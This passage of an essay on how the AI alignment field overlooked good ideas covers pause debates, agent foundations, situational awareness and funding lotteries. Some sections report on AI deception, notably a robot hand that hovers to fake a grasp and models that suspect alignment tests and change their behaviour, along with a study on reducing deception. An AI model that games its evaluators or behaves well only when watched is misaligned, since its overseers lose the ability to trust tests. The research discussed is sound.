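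She saw a double standard in people calling a slowdown impossibly ambitious after they had spent years trying to design a machine that could safely take over the world. She pointed out that countries fairly often restrain valuable technologies. For about thirty years, for example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that governments can hold back something people badly want, though it is a mixed model for AI policy because the caution may well have led to deaths.

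A slowdown could also begin with steps smaller than a treaty. Grace's examples included persuading researchers to change projects, getting laboratories to agree on when to stop, and publishing fewer useful results. Some researchers were already publishing less. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several easy ways to make language models more capable and deliberately wrote nothing about them. They got almost no credit for it, and for a time the group had trouble finding money and keeping staff.

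One of the most common arguments against slowing down AI development was that it could create an "overhang". If companies could afford to spend $10 billion on training a model but spent only $1 billion, somebody could later spend the full amount at once, and AI would suddenly become much more capable. Christiano argued on these grounds that slowing the growth of spending now could lead to a more dangerous jump later.

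Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to work on, assuming that something else would limit progress. Some sped up software and others increased spending, which together left very little to slow progress. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in software would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

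### Was this gatekeeping?

Grace says her account comes from one corner of a large community. Ngo offers better evidence, because LessWrong stores its users' votes. When he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the field's unwillingness to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he was afraid the field would alienate OpenAI. A new reader would have seen only the post's low score and could not have known that fear was partly responsible for it.

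There were also good arguments against pausing early. Carl Shulman, a respected thinker in the field, holds that the world will tolerate only so much pausing, and that a pause does more good later, when systems are more dangerous. If he is right, an early voluntary pause might use up that tolerance too soon. A newcomer can answer this argument, for instance by showing that a small early pause makes a later one easier, so it is a criticism of a particular policy and doesn't justify avoiding the subject.

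The silence didn't last. In the Big Picture AI Safety interviews, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, some safety researchers said their community had been wrong to neglect policy, while others thought it had been wrong to call for a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

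Grace was right that people should think hard about slowing AI down before ruling it out, because a policy that a national legislature can debate was worth a few people's time in 2015. Politicians also take up bad ideas, so their interest doesn't show that slowing AI down is a good one. Grace herself had no strong view on whether anybody should do it.

It is much harder to say whether earlier work would have succeeded. There was far less money in AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 than in the first nine months of 2025, when AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth, so fewer people would have had a reason to resist. But before ChatGPT, few voters or politicians had seen anything to worry them.

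People in the field could at least have slowed themselves down. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, and several researchers had joined that project because they thought searching the web would make a model more honest. Safety-minded researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic were building similar assistants at the time. Each group could say that others would build them anyway, though in Ngo's telling those others were mostly the other groups. An open discussion might have delayed chatbots by some months, perhaps longer. Even Ngo isn't confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

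### Agent foundations

Agent foundations made up nearly all of alignment research when MIRI led the field, but it is now a small part.

Two computer programs that can read each other's code play a game. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise betrays it. The two programs cooperate, though it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

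1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If that statement has a proof, each program can find it and learn that the other will cooperate.
3. By its own rule, each program then cooperates, so the statement is true.
4. The system can check steps 2 and 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement, and both programs cooperate.

This is a surprising result about how agents that understand each other can reach an agreement. It assumes the agents are programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, and nobody has used it to make a language model safer.

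Funders had early doubts about agent foundations. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $3.75 million to MIRI. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, explained that year that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers", and so would do little to attract new people. He at least gave a reason publicly, but it amounted to deferring to researchers who mostly didn't yet take the risks of AGI seriously, and a lack of funding also makes it harder for a subject to gain their support.

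Ngo was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in the field. He now thinks it is the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. In his view, a subject often looks hopelessly messy until somebody finds the simple theory behind it, as Newton did for motion and Darwin for living things. Far fewer people have seriously looked for such a theory of intelligence than have worked on making neural networks perform better. He also thinks Christiano's framework left out a promising combination, in which companies build AI by ordinary methods and researchers use a deeper theory of agents to align it.

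One reader of Ngo's history thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any simple theory would need absurd assumptions. Another argued that engineering often has to come first, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. A third replied that the steam engine example is partly wrong, because Joseph Black's experiments on heat helped James Watt improve the engine. Several readers worried that a good theory of intelligence would help people build dangerous AI as much as it helped them control it. Ngo's intuition is that it would help safety more, but he admits that his argument does not yet show this.

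The most telling comment came from someone with good reason to promote agent foundations, since the paper on cooperating programs credits them with its main result. They love the field as mathematics and philosophy but don't think it has much connection to the AI systems that companies are now building.

The examples of Newton and Darwin only weakly support Ngo's argument because of survivorship bias. But a lack of practical results after about twenty years of work by very few people isn't strong evidence against the subject either. It would be vindicated if someone used the theory to predict or prevent a failure that other methods miss in a real AI system, but until then the question remains open.

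### Concepts that machine learning resisted

In the fourth case, alignment was the new field and established machine-learning researchers were the gatekeepers. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met considered even the company's stated aim of building AGI eccentric.

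Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that machine learning researchers and alignment researchers lacked a shared set of basic concepts. In machine learning, a researcher gave a system a goal by writing a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Even the idea of telling an AI in plain English what to do didn't fit this framework. Neither did situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI and that someone may be testing it. When alignment researchers tried to explain such ideas, they met objections that seemed to them like nitpicking. Ngo thinks some of the resistance arose because accepting the ideas would have had awkward consequences for people's careers.

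He had first-hand experience of this. In August 2022 he and two colleagues posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which tried to put the field's main worries into terms that machine-learning researchers would accept. The paper argued that a capable system trained by current methods could learn to deceive the people scoring it, form its own goals and seek power to reach them. In one example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as though it was grasping the ball. Reviewers liked the paper, but a conference chair overruled them and rejected it as "too speculative".

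*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) was rejected at first, but the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the leading machine learning conferences, published it in 2024. By then readers could compare its argument with the behaviour of ChatGPT and its rivals. The chair was partly right, since the step from a robot hand that cheats to an AI that seeks power over people was speculative then and is still disputed. But the part about situational awareness has held up very well.

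The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before companies release them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Good behaviour in a test tells us much less if the model suspects it is being tested.

That figure shows how often the model suspects a test during tests. It would also help to know how often it suspects one in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test in 90% of its real work too, its suspicion would hardly depend on whether it was being tested, and it might behave much the same in both settings. If it suspected a test in only 10% of real work, suspicion would be nearly ten times as common in tests, and a model disposed to behave well only when watched could do so fairly reliably.

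It would also help to know how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during the company's own tests and reported that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for its earlier model Opus 5. But in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Sonnet 4.5, at least, behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

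Earlier attention to situational awareness could have helped only a little, because language models didn't show much of it before about 2022. Researchers could still have started sooner on designing tests that are harder for models to recognise, and on measuring how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour.

The success of situational awareness as a concept doesn't show that the field's other early concepts were useful. Ngo chose the example himself, and a list of the field's concepts from ten years ago would include several that have led to little. He thinks "goal misgeneralization", a term the field adopted partly to suit machine-learning researchers, made people more confused. He also complains that newer terms such as "scheming" are too vague to think clearly with, though one commenter replied that researchers already use "scheming" with some care. Ngo likes explanations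 of AI behaviour in terms of a model's "persona", but another commenter dismissed them as "unfalsifiable just so stories". Ngo concludes that the field should have paid less attention to what machine-learning researchers thought of its early ideas, although he grants that these researchers are good at making people more precise.

### Outside pressure or poor judgment?

Ngo blames the field's mistakes largely on a desire for prestige, fear of criticising powerful people, and the temptation to justify whatever brings influence. Among funders, he cites Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and took about eight years to act on them, partly because few prestigious people endorsed them.

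Wei Dai, a pioneer of digital currency and an early member of LessWrong, replied that this is too easy on MIRI. In his view, people, including those at MIRI, are very bad at strategy and philosophy. For about as long as Karnofsky was ignoring the danger, MIRI itself planned to build a self-improving AI with good values, using a small team that might include only one philosopher. Wei Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for that attempt.

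Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai pointed to a version from about 2013 and said he knew of no clear retraction until much later. He added that a former MIRI researcher had told him about a later effort to recruit people for a push towards AGI. Wei Dai also noted that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards more limited AI that would carry out particular tasks. The evidence for the earlier plan is good, but the evidence that MIRI still had it in 2016 is mostly second-hand.

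Ngo's other answer was that MIRI's plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents in theory, and a group that never got past that step would do little harm, whereas OpenAI's approach put large amounts of money and computing power into systems that nobody understood. This argument is a reasonable defence of MIRI's research, but not of its judgment about what a small team could achieve.

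Wei Dai's explanation is hard to test, because nearly any mistake can count as evidence that people are bad at strategy. Still, he had criticised MIRI's plan when most people on LessWrong supported it. His reply also weakens the claim that the field lost a great deal by giving MIRI so little money. Ngo can show that some people kept quiet out of fear and that Open Philanthropy gave weight to prestige, but not that the neglected people would have made better decisions.

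| Direction | Did influential people discourage it? | Has later evidence supported it? | Could earlier work have succeeded? | Verdict | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI would advance gradually, by familiar methods | They disagreed openly | Yes, so far | Hardly, before about 2012 | Borne out, though a late surge is possible | Strong for the past, weak for the future |
| Prosaic alignment as a research strategy | Some at MIRI did, with reasons | In part | Hardly | Disputed | Moderate |
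| Slowing AI down was worth discussing | Yes, mostly informally | Yes | Probably | Borne out | Moderate, mostly testimony |
| Slowing AI down is the right policy | Yes, often with reasons | Not settled | Unknown | Open | Weak |
| Agent foundations | Funders did, with reasons | Not yet | Unknown | Open | Weak in both directions |
| Situational awareness | Yes, in machine learning | Yes | A little, from about 2022 | Borne out | Strong that it exists, weaker on its effects |

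## What can a small field do to lose fewer good ideas?

Nobody knows in advance which neglected ideas are good, so saving more of the good ones also means spending time on bad ones. The earlier arithmetic suggested that a field loses the most good ideas when its judges all make the same mistakes. Most remedies therefore try to give an idea a second chance with someone who doesn't share the leaders' opinion. Shelter instead keeps new ideas away from outside judges until they are stronger.

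### Money for neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consulting company, used to put its profits into devices connecting brains to computers. When its staff decided that advanced AI might arrive too soon for the devices to help, they started a programme of "neglected approaches" to alignment. They argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible directions and that the popular ones might be dead ends, so it made sense to take "many shots on goal".

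If ten unrelated approaches each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With fifty approaches it is about 39%. But if each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 1%. A field can't tell which case applies just from the fact that ideas are neglected, since people also neglect ideas because they are bad.

AE Studio listed ten ideas, including using brain recordings as a training signal for AI and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. Another was to copy the brain mechanisms that make people care about others. The company guessed that researchers had ignored this idea because most of them trained in mathematics or computer science, and because they confused learning from the brain with assuming that AI will work like one. Neither explanation involves a gatekeeper. The company also planned small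 prizes for other people's neglected ideas, but the experts reviewing the entries could easily have favored ideas that fit the field's existing tastes.

The best-documented result concerns self-other overlap, the similarity between a model's internal activity when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy and tested whether increasing the overlap makes a language model less deceptive.

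In their main test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. Its goal is to steal an expensive object, and it knows which room the object is in. Bob wants the same object and asks where it is. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

The training used pairs of short phrases. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the numbers that one layer of the network produces for the two phrases, training adjusts the model to reduce

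$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2.$$

The phrases don't mention what is in any room, and nobody shows the model an honest answer. The rates of deception were:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | In a new treasure-hunt story, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
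| 78 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The two larger models lost about 0.4 points on a ten-point test of general ability. They could still mostly tell their own knowledge from Bob's, and a model that confused the two would be useless. In the smallest model, the honesty hardly carried over to the treasure hunt.

Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had commented on drafts of AE Studio's original plan, thought it unsurprising that a model trained to treat two questions alike would give the obvious answer to both. He also objected that the study didn't compare the method with ordinary training on honest answers, and that the burglar story had little to do with realistic deception, such as telling users what they want to hear.

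Vaiana replied that the training pushes the two patterns towards each other equally, so the model could just as well have become dishonest in both cases or ended up halfway. Every model they tried became more honest. He conceded that the team should probably make the missing comparison in future and that they hadn't shown that the effect carries over robustly to other behaviour.

Without the missing comparison, nobody can tell whether the method is better than simpler training. A second control, with pairs about Bob and Alice instead of Bob and the model, would help show whether it matters that the pairs involve the model itself. Still, this is roughly how a field should treat an unusual idea. The idea received a test and detailed criticism, and training all three models took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor.

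Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has only about 15 full-time staff. AE Studio is also a business promoting its own work. Its current website advertises press coverage and eligibility for government contracts, and says, without giving figures, that the field's money goes to "a handful of consensus agendas". The site also describes the team as grant-funded, so the programme no longer depends only on the company's profits. Needing no grantmaker's approval may have been the programme's best feature, and grant funding weakens it.

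### Teaching people to start their own agendas

In 2022 Adam Shimi tried to change who enters the field by running Refine, a three-month programme at the alignment company Conjecture for people who might develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that most training programmes rely on established researchers as mentors, and that newcomers pick up their mentors' way of seeing the problem. Refine instead had a generalist mentor, Shimi, who would criticise any approach without recruiting people to his own. After two weeks on the history of science and the main views of alignment, participants spent ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

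The Refine programme failed by its own measure. Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. One was still working on an agenda, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The five participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

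Shimi blamed the recruiting first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups linked to effective altruism and LessWrong, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could work independently, and taught the alignment problem more systematically at the start.

Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If a third of such trainees normally succeeded, a group of five would still have no successes about 13% of the time. Three months is also very short for a new research agenda. Still, reporting the score candidly is more informative than listing satisfied participants, as most programmes do.

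Shimi did not run a second cohort. He came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. He also thought MATS and similar programmes were filling much of the gap, though he expected them to do less to reach people from very different backgrounds.

### Drawing lots

A funder can also leave part of the decision to chance. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws at random from the rest. Suppose a funder can pay for 10 of 30 acceptable proposals, and 6 of the 30 are on topics its reviewers dislike. If the reviewers choose all 10, they fund none of the 6. If they give up 5 of their choices and the funder draws those 5 from the remaining 25 proposals, each disliked proposal has a 20% chance, and on average about one is funded.

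The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for unusual ideas that might transform a subject. Three panel members, who don't see the applicant's name, each vote on whether a proposal is potentially transformative and workable. Proposals with at least two yes votes enter the draw.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) lists the results up to 2019. Of 394 applications, the panels rejected 308 and the lottery rejected 30, so the panel was the main obstacle for a newcomer with a strange idea. In 2016 and 2018 there was enough money for every proposal that passed the panel, so chance played no part.

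The council also surveyed applicants, and 126 of 325 replied. Of these, 63% found the lottery acceptable for this scheme and 40% for other grants. Among those who knew their result, 78% of winners approved, compared with 44% of applicants the panel had rejected. Three quarters said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on the application, which was typically about ten days. The survey didn't measure what the grants produced.

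The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany came closer to testing that. Its "Experiment!" scheme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number from a lottery drum containing all the eligible proposals. One reason for the lottery was that less experienced jurors tended to follow senior ones in the final discussion, the kind of deference that starts an information cascade.

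Knoke's article on the foundation's website, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of projects led to publications, whether chosen by the jury or by lottery. Women's share of grants rose from one in six to one in four, which matched their share of applications. DORA (2025), an organisation that campaigns for better ways of judging research, adds that more early-career researchers and more minority subject areas received funding. The increase in minority subject areas is the most relevant change here, since it concerns topics as well as people.

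The equal publication rates are encouraging but weak evidence. If each group had 70 projects, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. A jury might also be better at spotting the rare project that changes a subject, which a count of projects with publications wouldn't show. Foundation staff had also cut several hundred applications per round to about a hundred before the jury or the lottery drum chose among them.

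*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) describes a German scheme that goes further, drawing lots first and reviewing only the winners. The share of women among applicants rose and estimated costs fell, while applicants split almost evenly over whether they preferred it. Drawing lots first prevents reviewers from filtering out strange ideas before the draw, but it discards good and bad proposals alike. The British Academy has extended its own trial of a partial lottery, partly to learn about longer-term results.

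A lottery can only fund proposals that people submit, but it might encourage them to submit ideas a leader dislikes, because that dislike would no longer decide which proposals get funded. In the German scheme, 84% of the grant holders surveyed thought the lottery encouraged riskier applications, though they had all won funding.

### Dismissals that expire

When leaders dismiss a topic, they could write down why and what would make them look again. In 1921 Einstein and Haber might have written that Polanyi's theory needed an attraction that intervening molecules don't screen, and that they would reconsider it if somebody found one. London's calculation later met that condition, but few leading chemists were still paying attention. So a written dismissal should also name someone to check whether the condition has been met, and a date for checking.

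Navaie (2026) proposes a similar process for secrecy in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The paper sets out eight principles for the field, including full reporting of failures and independent checks of important claims. Researchers who want to withhold dangerous material would have to go through a committee that includes outside members. The committee would state the threat, the likely harm and possible safeguards, and set a date or event for reconsidering the decision. Its members would sign a public log, and anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision.

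Navaie designed this procedure for withheld results, but a funder could adapt it for unpopular topics. In 2017, Open Philanthropy publicly gave a reason for its doubts about agent foundations. It could also have said that it would look again in three years, or sooner if the theory predicted something about a real AI system. Refine used a modest version of the procedure by requiring participants to write something up about each idea they dropped.

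If a senior researcher dismisses 100 ideas a year and spends an hour writing each explanation, that takes about two and a half working weeks. This is a lot for one of the few people everybody wants to consult, but less than one junior researcher would spend on a single six-month project. A written dismissal might also start a bigger cascade than a remark over lunch, because it is easier to pass on. The researcher can reduce this risk by saying how strong the evidence is. Some leaders would stop answering newcomers if they had to write explanations, so the rule suits funders and programme directors, who have to give an answer anyway.

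Nobody has tested whether such a rule saves good ideas. Navaie's evidence concerns a different problem. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded all ten, and Navaie says the proposal is not yet "a validated intervention". Demanding more evidence could also hurt newcomers, who have less time and money to produce it. Navaie allows for this by requiring less of exploratory work. Researchers need only label their conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

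Navaie also hopes that more open records will let outsiders challenge a close-knit community. Publishing in another field's journals goes further, because the people judging the work don't depend on the same leaders. Many of the papers that revived after decades did so when researchers in another discipline found a use for them. But publishing elsewhere adds months of delay and takes a lot of translation, which can fail because either side lacks the background it needs. One LessWrong commenter wanted alignment research to draw on a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something a body does in its surroundings. Alignment researchers found the ideas foreign, and people who knew the ideas lacked the technical training to develop them.

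### Is it sometimes better to keep outsiders away?

Richard Ngo thinks alignment researchers did too much translating. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he compares their early ideas to butterflies, which careless handling would damage, and says that premature exposure to machine-learning researchers harmed those ideas.

One of Ngo's examples is a project at OpenAI under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. It studied how a strong model learns from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Ngo thinks that framing the question in machine-learning terms made the project unpromising from the start. A commenter replied that the framing was deliberate, so that machine-learning researchers could contribute, but agreed that it hadn't worked out. Ngo is less sure about Owain Evans's research on how models use facts they learned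 in training that aren't in the prompt. In that case, translating the question into machine-learning terms seems to have led to interesting experiments.

The OpenAI example also shows a danger of closed groups, because privacy there protected a leader's project at least as much as it protected a young idea. Ngo criticised the project inside the company and now wishes he had also done so in public. Researchers elsewhere who were deciding whether to work on the same question didn't hear his doubts.

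Polanyi's thesis in Budapest and the quantum physicists' newsletter give some historical support for sheltering ideas, and Zollman's simulations also support it for small groups with little evidence. But these examples leave out the closed groups that sheltered a bad idea for twenty years and were forgotten.

*AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) shows how hard it is to shelter researchers from a field's expectations. It describes a month-long seminar where thirty people could think about the foundations of alignment without having to produce anything. When the organisers said they wouldn't judge anyone's output, participants didn't believe them and tried to guess what they secretly wanted. Openly telling participants to do ambitious theory and not to expect results within a month worked better. Participants gave the seminar a recommendation score of 9.1 out of 10, but that is weak evidence about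 the quality of their ideas. The mentors included Ngo, Kulveit and Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in Refine, so the seminar freed people from deadlines more than from the field's existing views.

A closed group is most useful when nobody can test an idea yet and outsiders object mainly to its unfamiliar terms. Its members then have to criticise the idea themselves. If a junior member can tell the leader in writing that an idea is wrong and still expect a job next year, the group is probably protecting ideas. A group that also discourages criticism from its own members is protecting its leaders. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk failed in this way because it also blocked rebuttals. DeepMind's interpretability team set a much better example when it publicly gave up its favourite method.

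Records can help show whether a group favors its leaders' ideas when members are too polite or too frightened to say so. Suppose a group has dropped 12 of the 20 ideas that its junior members proposed five years ago, but none of the 6 that its leaders proposed. If the leaders' ideas had faced the same 60% chance of being dropped, the chance of all 6 surviving would have been about 0.4%. The leaders may have had better ideas, though, so the group could ask outsiders to rate both sets without knowing who proposed each idea.

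Ngo believes the alignment community has become the gatekeeper. He says most of the people with important new concepts, including those who explain models through their "personas", work apart from the organisations with most of the money and jobs. Critics complain that the persona work is unfalsifiable. Its supporters could respond by writing down, before an experiment, a result that their theory rules out. They could keep the note private and publish it with its date once the results are in, which would give a new idea some protection from early criticism and still let critics check it.
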